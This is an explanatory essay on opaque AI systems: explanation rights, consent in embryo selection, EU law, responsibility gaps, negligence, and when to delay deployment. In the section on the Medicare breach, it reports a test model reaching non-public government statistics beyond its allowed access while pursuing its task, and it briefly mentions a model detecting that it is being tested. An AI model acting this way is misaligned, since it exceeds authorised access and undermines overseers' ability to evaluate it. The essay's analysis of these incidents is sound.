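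Planning is a bigger problem. He could raise his score to 700 and be refused again because the program was really responding to something else. A loan officer with the final say could follow the stated standard and overrule the program, but this does not help the applicant if officers simply accept its recommendations. The bank could solve the problem by treating its reasons as a promise. If it refuses someone only because his score is below 700, it would have to lend to him once he reaches 700, provided nothing else has changed. This would make the bank's decisions slightly less accurate, but applicants could rely on what it told them.

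### Is it a double standard?

We can't inspect a loan officer's brain to see how he reached a decision, either. According to Ross, Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed regulations would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people normally meet, and higher than necessary. We usually ask an official only for reasons that make sense to most other people, even though they may not be the reasons behind his decision. Ross adds that we often don't ask even this of specialists.

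Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that the double standard can be appropriate. A strong reason to agree with them is that many institutions can use the same program, whereas each employs its own staff. Suppose officers at five banks each wrongly refuse 15% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.15⁵, or less than one in 10,000. If all five banks switch to the program that wrongly refuses only 9%, and it works from the same facts each time, they will all refuse the same people. Each bank then makes fewer mistakes, but the share of good applicants who can't get a loan from any of them rises from less than 0.01% to 9%.

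Human mistakes are not really independent, since officers at different banks may share the same prejudices. But the comparison shows why a lower error rate doesn't settle the matter. When many institutions depend on the same system, a person it misjudges has nowhere else to go, and so has a greater need for an explanation. Something similar may have happened to Kyle Behm, whose applications all involved a personality test.

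People also have long experience of how other people go wrong. A manager may suspect that an officer is tired or dislikes young men, but she is unlikely to guess that a program has learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Ordinary supervision therefore catches fewer of a program's mistakes than of a person's.

Programs are also easier to test than people, which makes a higher standard easier to meet. A bank can run the same application through its program again with one fact changed and see whether the answer changes. It can't do this with an officer, who will remember the first application. So it is fair to demand tests of a program that would be impossible with a person, even though Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody should demand a complete account of a program's workings when people can't give one of their own.

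### What consent requires

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a good test of whether patients' consent to an opaque tool settles what their doctors owe them. A clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory, and typically two to four embryos develop far enough to use. An embryologist chooses one to place in the uterus. Some clinics now film the embryos as they grow and let a program rank them.

Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*, recommend telling patients about the tool's limitations and unknowns, the use of their data and images, the benefits and harms found in randomised trials, and how the model arrives at its recommendation. The last item is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that patients don't need to know the basis of a prediction, only the risks, benefits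 and confidence that go with it. Embryologists can easily explain their own choices to a couple using features such as the number and symmetry of an embryo's cells, but these features don't predict a live birth very well.

The basis of a prediction matters when it conflicts with the patients' values. Researchers have reported that male and female embryos develop differently in the first few days, so a program that scores embryos could favour one sex without anyone intending it. Some couples would object to this if they knew. If the program raised the share of boys from 51% to 55%, a clinic would need records of about 1,200 births to have a good chance of noticing. It would be quicker to run the program on stored embryos whose sex is known from genetic tests and compare the scores of males and females. The clinic could then tell couples what it found, even if it couldn't explain how the program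 works.

Couples also need the right performance figure. One program, called IVY, scored 0.93 at distinguishing embryos that led to a pregnancy with a fetal heartbeat from those that didn't. But critics pointed out that most of the embryos in the study were so poor that a clinic would have discarded them. Afnan and colleagues add that a program that could only guess the mother's age from the image might score well across all patients, because younger women are more likely to become pregnant. That score would be even more misleading, since the program would be useless to any one couple, whose embryos all have the same mother.

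The best evidence for informing patients' consent would come from trials that compare the program with an embryologist. Afnan and colleagues found no such trials in 2021. In 2024 Peter Illingworth and colleagues published one with 1,066 patients in *Nature Medicine*. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% when a program chose the embryo and 48.2% when embryologists did. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 7.7 percentage points in the embryologists' favour to 4.3 in the program's. The team had hoped to rule out a loss of more than 5 points but could not. Couples told this would know more about what they were agreeing to than couples told only that the program was "93% accurate".

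Some philosophers think that consent of this kind still falls short. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that doctors will be obliged to follow systems that clearly outperform them, even though they won't be able to share the reasoning with their patients or discuss it with them. Afnan and colleagues warn of a related danger, "machine paternalism", in which clinicians rarely dare to challenge the program and patients lose their say. This is a real loss if the program recommends a treatment, because a couple may weigh pain, cost and risk differently from the program. The loss is smaller if the program only ranks embryos, as long as the couple can decline to use it and are told what it tends to favour.

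Consent also has limits that better information can't remove. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that an unconscious patient can't give it, and that asking for consent makes no sense when a program is choosing which of two patients to treat. They add that patients may find it especially hard to compare a new technology with a doctor's judgement. The loan applicant can read every document the bank gives her and agree to the procedure, but if the alternative is a leaking roof, her agreement doesn't show that the procedure is fair.

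### The law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make such decisions with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract requires it, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The regulation also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, as *Explanation and the right to explanation* notes.

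In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found her a poor risk. When she asked for the reasons, the credit firm said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested her credit was very good.

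The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The court said it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which a credit firm can test even on an opaque program.

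The court's main reason was that people can't contest a decision without understanding what led to it, which is close to Vredenburgh's argument. But the words "actually applied" seem to exclude a justification made up afterwards, however sensible. On this point the law requires more than Muralidharan and colleagues do. A company that considers its method a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

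The ruling covers more than fully automated refusals. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 judgment in which the court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. So a bank can't necessarily avoid these duties by having an employee sign the refusal letter.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which applies even when a human makes the final decision. A person affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

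Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the systems that Article 86 covers, so the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Those systems include programs that assess people's credit and programs that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. They don't include ordinary programs that read medical scans, because the Act deals with most medical software separately. The woman who wants to repair her roof could therefore use Article 86. A patient whom a public hospital's program had ruled out for chemotherapy probably could too, but a woman whose mammogram was read by a program could not.

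## Who is responsible when an opaque system does harm?

Suppose the scan-reading program clears a woman who has cancer, and the tumour has spread by the time a doctor finds it. She may want an explanation, and she will probably also ask whose fault it was and who will pay for her care. The makers can say they never wrote a rule that produced this result, and the health service can say it had no way of knowing the program would misread her scan.

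Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known the relevant facts or been able to find them out. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition. A driver who has known for a month that her brakes are failing also lacks control at the moment of the crash, but people blame her for deciding to drive, which she did control.

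### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause harms for which nobody meets these conditions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if that person had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has both. The operator answers for what it does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
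3. A learning machine acts on what it has picked up from examples or from its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. So for some of the harms it causes, it is unfair to blame either of them.
5. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. So there will be harms for which nobody can fairly answer.

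Andreas Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and Matthias argues that it therefore cannot fairly be held responsible. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that armies should not use them, because a just war requires someone to answer for wrongful deaths.

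The third premise is most convincing for machines that keep learning while people use them. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. A hospital can avoid this by using a fixed version of the scan reader, but Matthias would still see a problem, because a trained network stays opaque even after it stops learning.

The fifth premise is too sweeping. A bank can score loan applicants with a model that its staff can understand, even if perhaps nobody could run a tower's lifts or read a million scans a year as well with simple rules. Deployers decide on each use separately, and in some cases they can avoid the gap while giving up little.

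### Knowing the rate but not the victims

The weakest point is the step from the third premise to the fourth. Suppose a hospital group uses a diagnostic tool on 200,000 cases a year, and good tests have shown that it makes a serious error in one case in 1,000. The group should expect about 200 serious errors a year. If the errors are independent, the number will fall between about 172 and 228 in 95% of years, and a year without any is practically impossible. The group can therefore predict the number of serious errors fairly accurately, even though it can't predict which patients the tool will harm.

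Matthias rejects such figures in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to settle who is responsible. He is right that the figure lets no one predict the executive's half-hour wait. But the hospital group decided to use the tool on 200,000 cases, not on one particular patient's scan. It controlled that decision and knew what would follow from it. If a company sold 200,000 kettles knowing that one in 1,000 would catch fire, nobody would excuse it because it couldn't say which ones.

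Knowing the rate therefore removes an excuse, but it doesn't show that the group did wrong. In law, someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies being to blame, while someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong. The group has a good justification if doctors working without the tool would have made 400 serious errors in the same cases, but if they would have made 100, it has none, and it can't use the excuse that nobody understands the tool.

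The group can reasonably owe some patients compensation even if its decision to use the tool was justified and it did nothing blameworthy. The 200 patients whom the tool harms may not all be among the 400 whom doctors would have harmed. If doctors would have treated 150 of the 200 correctly, the group's decision made those 150 worse off.

This argument hardly depends on how the system works. Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* similarly argues that doctors and hospitals can use opaque systems accountably without explanations of their outputs. But a measured failure rate covers only the failures that testers thought to count. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child. Its makers may have excellent data on how often it falls downstairs but no data on galloping.

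Courts have faced this problem with much simpler equipment. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in an Edinburgh street. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords still held the workers' employer liable, because a child getting burned was foreseeable, even if not in that way. By the same reasoning, the maker of a heavy robot that runs around a living room can foresee that it may hit a child, whatever gait it learns.

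### When not knowing is the fault

The case is different when the hospital group has no reliable error rate. Suppose it has tried the tool on only 300 cases and seen no serious error. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100, which would mean 2,000 serious errors a year. If 1,500 occur, the group can truthfully say that it didn't know, but it could have found out by testing a few thousand cases.

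Holly Smith called this culpable ignorance in a 1983 paper. Her example is a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know that the dose is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the earlier act that left him ignorant from the later act he performed in ignorance. Philosophers still disagree about whether he is to blame for the baby's blindness or only for not reading the journal.

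She describes several ways people can be at fault for their own ignorance, and a deployer could be at fault in each of them. It could fail to investigate by never testing the tool on its own patients. It could prevent later discovery by signing a contract that forbids outside tests or by deleting the records that would show errors. Or it could have the evidence and fail to draw the conclusion, as a hospital would if it read the Michigan results on Epic's sepsis model but never checked its own alerts.

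One objection is that the doctor may not have realised he was running a risk by leaving the journal unread. If he honestly thought it contained nothing important, his ignorance seems to rest on further ignorance, and it is hard to find a moment when he knowingly did wrong. Some philosophers conclude that people are to blame much less often than we think. Deployers of an opaque system can seldom use this defence, because they usually know that nobody can explain the system and that tests are the only protection.

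In other cases, nobody could have discovered the failure in advance. It may be too rare for any feasible test to catch, or may appear only when thousands of copies of a program interact. These cases come closest to the gap that Matthias describes. Even here, the deployer knew it was taking a risk of unknown size, and people can ask whether it should have taken that risk with other people's health.

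### What due care requires

The duty to find out can't be unlimited, since a deployer could always run one more test. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, Leslie (2019) makes the effort depend on the stakes. A spam filter needs less oversight than a program that detects cancer in blood samples. Leslie advises teams to look at the context and possible impact first, and to use standard interpretable techniques when they can. If a team still wants a black-box system, he advises it to weigh the risks thoroughly, look for additional tools to help interpret the system, and plan how to explain its results to the people affected.

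Leslie also treats accountability as something to arrange both before and after a team finishes its model. For the hospital group, this and the duty to find out would mean at least the following:

- Before using the tool, it measures the rate of serious errors on its own patients, and asks the makers which failures they know about and which they have never tested for.
- It gives a named person enough knowledge of the tool's limits to recognise trouble, and the authority to switch it off.
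- It follows up patients after the tool has given its verdict, including those whom it cleared, so that errors come to light.
- When the makers or staff report a fault, it investigates, and it tells the patients who may have come to harm.

A statement of characterised reliability can serve the same purpose as the manual in Matthias's second premise. If the makers state that the scan reader finds 90% of cancers in adults aged 50 to 70 on two makes of scanner, a hospital that uses it on thirty-year-olds is responsible for the result. If the hospital stays within those limits and the true figure is 70%, the makers are responsible. Dividing responsibility this way doesn't require anyone to predict the system's verdict on any particular scan.

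### The same risk and different luck

Imagine two clinics that both skip these precautions. Each uses the same untested program on 500 patients. Neither knows that the program makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 cases on average. Each clinic has about a 61% chance of harming nobody, and the chance that exactly one of them harms someone is about 48%. In that case, one clinic faces angry relatives and perhaps a lawsuit, while the other considers its new technology a success.

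Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel's example is a driver who has neglected his brakes. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for a death, but if no child appears, he has only been a little careless. People judge him very differently in the two cases, although he had no control over whether a child appeared. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel worse than a bystander would, and would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling agent-regret.

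The two clinics made equally bad decisions when they skipped the tests, and it seems right to criticise them equally. But only one harmed a patient, and it owes that patient an apology, medical care and money. A careful clinic that harms someone may owe much the same, and like the lorry driver it should not shrug off the harm, but it doesn't deserve the same criticism. Separating blame from what the victim is owed makes moral luck less puzzling, although it doesn't remove the feeling that the driver who kills a child has done something worse.

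The result of a decision doesn't prove whether the decision was good or bad. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for the tendency to forget this. A result can still be evidence, though. Suppose a clinic's tests put an AI system's error rate at one in 1,000, and the clinic then sees five serious errors in 500 patients. If the tested rate were correct, that would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 times. The test was almost certainly wrong, and someone should find out whether the clinic could have known.

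Luck also matters less as the number of cases grows. Unlike the lucky driver, the hospital group with 200,000 cases has no real chance of avoiding all harm. Luck still affects whether it has a rare disaster, such as one caused by a faulty update.

### Is there still a gap?

Due care reduces the number of harms that nobody answers for, but it may not remove them all, and philosophers disagree about those that remain. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates gaps in responsibility, and describes responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of machine. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises one of Tigard's arguments as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm back to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't the kind of thing we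 can sensibly blame, then there is no proper target of blame, so it is a mistake to say that a target is missing.

The second half of the dilemma would not satisfy the woman with the missed cancer. She may accept that nobody is to blame, as with an illness or a storm, and still object that a hospital chose to put her in this position. *Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with Tigard that people hold one another responsible all the time despite gaps in knowledge and control, but finds that he doesn't clearly explain what justifies this. It argues, drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. This argument applies well to deployers, because a hospital that expects to answer for the tool's errors has a reason to start counting them.

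In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias treated several separate problems as one. The table applies their four gaps to the scan reader.

| Gap | How it could arise with the scan reader | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability (whom to blame) | The makers, the hospital and the radiologist each make a small slip, and together they miss a cancer | Giving someone enough knowledge and power to prevent the harm |
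| Moral accountability (explaining one's conduct to others) | A radiologist can't say why she trusted the program | Training in its limits and in her own role |
| Public accountability (answering to citizens) | Only a private contractor knows how the service chose the threshold | Officials who understand the system well enough to answer for it |
| Active responsibility (preventing harm in future) | Engineers see missed cancers as the hospital's problem | Clear duties, and the training and motivation to carry them out |

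They don't think explainable AI would close all four. An expert may be able to reconstruct an error months later even though nobody could have foreseen it. Conversely, the head of a car company is to blame if he puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, even if the vehicle remains opaque.

One of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's examples shows how blame can fall on the person closest to an accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone. US investigators blamed the operator's inattention, and also found that Uber's poor safety procedures had contributed. Prosecutors decided not to charge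 the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but she had no say in how Uber designed the software or whether the company sent her out alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to identify in advance everyone whose decisions shape what a system does, so that companies and regulators can be blamed as well as drivers.

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs someone, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whoever decides may suffer for years and face unfair blame. Giving the choice to a machine, which would not suffer, could spare people this burden, provided that nobody then insists on blaming a person. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable, and he suggests that social insurance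 funds could compensate anyone harmed.

Danaher's argument doesn't cover the scan reader, because a missed cancer is an ordinary mistake. There was a right answer, and the program failed to give it. Even with the ventilator, people have to decide beforehand whether the program should save the most years of life or give everyone an equal chance, and they can be held responsible for that decision. Ezio Di Nucci similarly objects that managers who delegate a choice remain as responsible for the result as if they had chosen themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it could not have been, as when two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator. That seems right, but parties to an arbitration usually agree to it and can argue their case, while a patient whom an opaque program passes over can do neither.

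### Negligence

Courts often have to decide whether someone took enough care, and the best-known formula for doing so comes from a runaway barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Nobody was on board to raise the alarm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things, which were the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of taking precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

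B < P × L

Suppose each of the hospital group's 200 serious errors costs the patient 50,000 euros on average. Having a doctor check the tool's least certain verdicts would prevent 100 of these errors, avoiding an expected loss of 5 million euros a year. By this formula, the group is negligent if it skips the checks when they cost 3 million euros, but not when they cost 8 million.

The formula also shows why not knowing the rate is a poor defence. After only 300 clean tests, the expected loss could still be as high as 2,000 × 50,000, or 100 million euros a year. A test of 3,000 cases would show whether the group faces a loss anywhere near that size. The test is itself a precaution, and at perhaps 1 million euros it would cost little compared with the loss it could prevent.

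Judges rarely do such sums, and the formula treats the group's savings and the patients' harm as interchangeable, even though the group saves the 8 million euros and the patients bear the harm. Following common practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. So a hospital could not defend itself only by showing that hundreds of others had bought the same program.

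The greater difficulty is proof. A patient who sues for negligence normally has to show what the defendant should have done and that doing it would have prevented her injury. If nobody can say why the program missed her cancer, she may not be able to show that more testing would have saved her.

### The new EU rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives injured people another way to seek compensation. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whereas lawyers disputed whether the old one did.

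Under the directive, a product's opacity can count against the manufacturer instead of a patient who brings a claim. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty because the product is technically complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and adds that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

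The rules won't help everyone who is harmed. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. If an update cut the scan reader's detection rate from 90% to 72%, a woman whose cancer it missed would have a good argument that it was defective. If it still found 90% of cancers, as its makers had stated, hers may be one of the 60 it was expected to miss, and she would struggle to show a defect. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a loan applicant whom a bank wrongly refused could not claim under it.

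It also applies mainly to manufacturers, and a hospital that only uses the scan reader is not normally liable under it. A hospital that substantially modifies the program outside the manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer, so hospitals that retrain their own copies should take legal advice. Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But a manufacturer that could have found the defect by testing probably can't use this defence merely because nobody understood how the program worked.

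A government could set up a fund that pays people who fall outside these rules, regardless of who was at fault. New Zealand has compensated people injured in accidents this way since 1974. Such a fund would help the woman whose cancer was one of the expected 60. However, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such schemes can draw attention away from preventing harm. A government could reduce that danger by charging deployers according to the number of errors their systems make, which would also give the government a reason to demand those figures.

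### OpenAI and the Medicare breach

A recent case in Australia involved harm that no one intended. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing got into non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers to its task and reached no personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the company learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

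On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He called the breach accidental but said that it should not have happened and that the company's response was "not good enough".

The breach and the delay raise different questions. OpenAI could say that nobody told the model to enter the site, and Matthias might see a responsibility gap in the breach. But the company chose to run the model where it could reach the internet, and for at least six weeks it didn't notice what the model had done. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper internet use. If OpenAI could have done this in June, its ignorance looks like the kind Smith described, but the new alarms don't prove that it could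 have. US courts generally don't let claimants use later precautions to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to take them.

The delay involved no responsibility gap, because by August people at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have telephoned the Australian government. Kwon explained that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. The model's opacity had nothing to do with that choice.

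OpenAI was also lucky, because the same lack of supervision could have let a model into patients' records, and the company would then have faced a far angrier inquiry for the same conduct. The response led to changes, much as *Find the Gap* would predict. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. KBC reports that the company now plans to notify those affected even before it fully understands an incident, and that it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon said that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such incidents. If Australian law had already required this within 48 hours, the email about Medicare would have been at least eight days late.

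## When is it right to wait?

A deployer can often put off its decision until someone has studied the system further. Suppose the health service could let the scan reader judge scans on its own from today, or wait a year for a study that would reveal any serious flaw. Waiting would spare patients harm if the scan reader has such a flaw, but would leave them without a better service for a year if it doesn't.

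### Deploy now or wait a year?

The choice depends on five quantities. The benefits and harms have to be in the same unit, such as healthy years of life.

- b is the benefit of a year's use if the program is sound.
- q is the chance that it has a hidden flaw.
- h is the harm it does in a year if it has one.
- d is the number of years before anyone discovers the flaw.
- L is the loss that remains even after the service stops using the program.

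Deploying now brings a 1 − q chance of gaining b, which the service would give up by waiting. It also brings a chance q of suffering h for each of d years, with L on top. After that, the two choices come to the same thing, because either way the service ends up using a sound program or dropping a flawed one. So deploying now is better when

(1 − q)b > q(hd + L)

Suppose b is 100, q is 0.05, h is 200 and d is 1. If all the harm ends when the service switches the program off, L is 0. The two sides then come to 95 and 10, so the service should deploy. If L is 10,000, they come to 95 and 510, so it should wait. The answer changes when L reaches 1,700.

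A missed cancer may be irreversible for the patient, but it belongs in h, because the misses stop when the service stops using the program. L covers damage that continues after that. For instance, if the service had dismissed its radiologists and closed its training posts, it would be years before anyone could read the scans properly again.

Slow discovery of a flaw matters less than one might expect. With L at 0, waiting would become the better choice only if the flaw stayed hidden for nine and a half years. Epic's first sepsis model was in use for about three years before the Michigan team published its test.

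### Option value

The calculation comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and, separately, Claude Henry (1974) studied projects such as building on wild land. If nobody knows how much people will value a valley, a developer should build more slowly, because it is possible to build later but not to restore the valley. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible step. A delay has this value only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

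A project can therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be worth delaying. Suppose the health service would use the scan reader for ten years, with L at 10,000. Deploying now has an expected benefit of 950 and an expected loss of 510, which leaves 440. Waiting a year gives up 95 of the benefit but avoids the whole loss, which leaves 855. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result for companies making irreversible investments, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the two approaches.

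The argument assumes that the service learns by waiting, but sometimes people learn mainly by going ahead, as Waymo did when it measured its rate of serious injuries on public roads. A small trial may then be better than either choice. If the service used the program at one hospital and kept all its radiologists, it would learn a lot and risk very little of L, because L in this case depends on how widely the service uses the program. A small trial would not limit the risk in this way if a single copy of the system could do irreversible damage.

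### What the calculation leaves out

Often nobody knows q, the chance of a flaw, and this matters more when the possible loss, L, is large. With L at 0, deploying now is better for any q below one in three, so experts whose estimates of q range from 0.1% to 10% would all give the same advice. With L at 10,000, deploying now is better only if q is below about 1%, so the same experts would disagree.

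The study may also miss the flaw. If it has a chance s of finding one, waiting avoids only that share of the expected loss, and deploying now is better when

(1 − q)b > s × q(hd + L)

With L at 10,000, the study needs at least a 19% chance of finding the flaw to be worth a year's delay. A study might fall short of that if the language model can detect when it is being tested. The expected loss is still 510, which is reason for concern, and the service would do better to look for a study more likely to find the flaw.

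### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers often discuss this choice in terms of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require people to act against a serious harm before anyone has proved it.

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. They agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. A rule like this would allow the health service to wait a year but not require it to.

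A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners issued a stronger form, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. On a strict reading, the service couldn't use the scan reader until its makers had shown it to be safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids waiting as well as acting. Suppose the service's doctors miss 100 cancers a year and the program would miss 60. Waiting then threatens health too, and nobody has proved it safe. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice a new technology's dangers more easily than the harm of going without it. He would keep a narrower rule for catastrophes.

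Stephen Gardiner tried to repair the principle in 2006 by stating when it makes sense to guard only against the worst case. He took three conditions from John Rawls: the people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face a possible outcome they can't accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block anything by imagining a disaster. The decision about the scan reader doesn't meet these conditions, because the service can measure the reader's error rates and the 40 extra cancers matter a great deal.

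In a 2015 book, Daniel Steel answers this problem by requiring that precautions be proportionate. A precaution must pass the same test as the activity it is meant to prevent, so a ban fails if it threatens a harm as serious, and as well supported by evidence, as the one it would prevent. If several precautions pass, people should choose the one with the smallest drawbacks. A ban on the scan reader would fail because doctors alone would miss some cancers that it catches. Having a radiologist look at every scan, as in the MASAI trial, would probably pass.

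### Harder to change later

Waiting for evidence from use has a drawback now called Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many other things depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

In the calculation, L therefore grows with d. After a year of using the scan reader alone, most of the radiologists could return to their old work. After ten years, many would have retired, and few younger doctors would have learned to read scans.

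Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can easily reverse. The service could pay its radiologists to keep reading a tenth of the scans, to maintain their skills and help them notice a flaw. If this reduced L from 10,000 to 0, deploying now would again be better than waiting, by 95 to 10. The arrangement would be worthwhile if it cost less than 85 a year. A deployer that says it can't wait should at least be asked how much it has spent on being able to stop using the system.

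### Risks that other people bear

The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Suppose a company gains 95 from a system that exposes its neighbours to an expected loss of 10. The total is positive, so the calculation supports going ahead, although the neighbours gain nothing.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this is the wrong way to justify a risk. He holds that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. Without such exceptions, nobody could drive past a pedestrian. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians, for example, benefit from buses, deliveries and ambulances.

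Cancer screening can meet this standard. The people whose cancers the program might miss are also the people who gain if it finds more, and they can decline to take part. The standard is much harder to meet when a company tests a dangerous system that could harm strangers who have never heard of the test.

### The people who die waiting

Delay also harms people without their consent. If the scan reader would find 40 more cancers a year than doctors do, waiting a year leaves 40 people with a cancer that the service could have found. They won't know this, so they are unlikely to complain.

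In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies for driverless cars. One allowed the cars on US roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, the earlier start saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A death like that is as irreversible as anything in L and should count in b. Waiting is irreversible for people who die before it ends, though those who argue for caution sometimes treat it as the reversible choice.

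A delay therefore needs an end date. By waiting a year for a study, the service loses 95 and avoids an expected loss of 510, but if the study never finishes, it loses another 95 every year. After about five and a half years, it has lost more by waiting than the delay was meant to save. People can weigh a delay that ends with results in March, but if they agree to wait until they understand the system, they may wait for decades, as they would have with lithium.

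### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Another argument against waiting is that it achieves nothing, because others will deploy the system regardless. Those who make this argument usually mean it as a justification, though people often call it an excuse. They claim that going ahead makes matters no worse.

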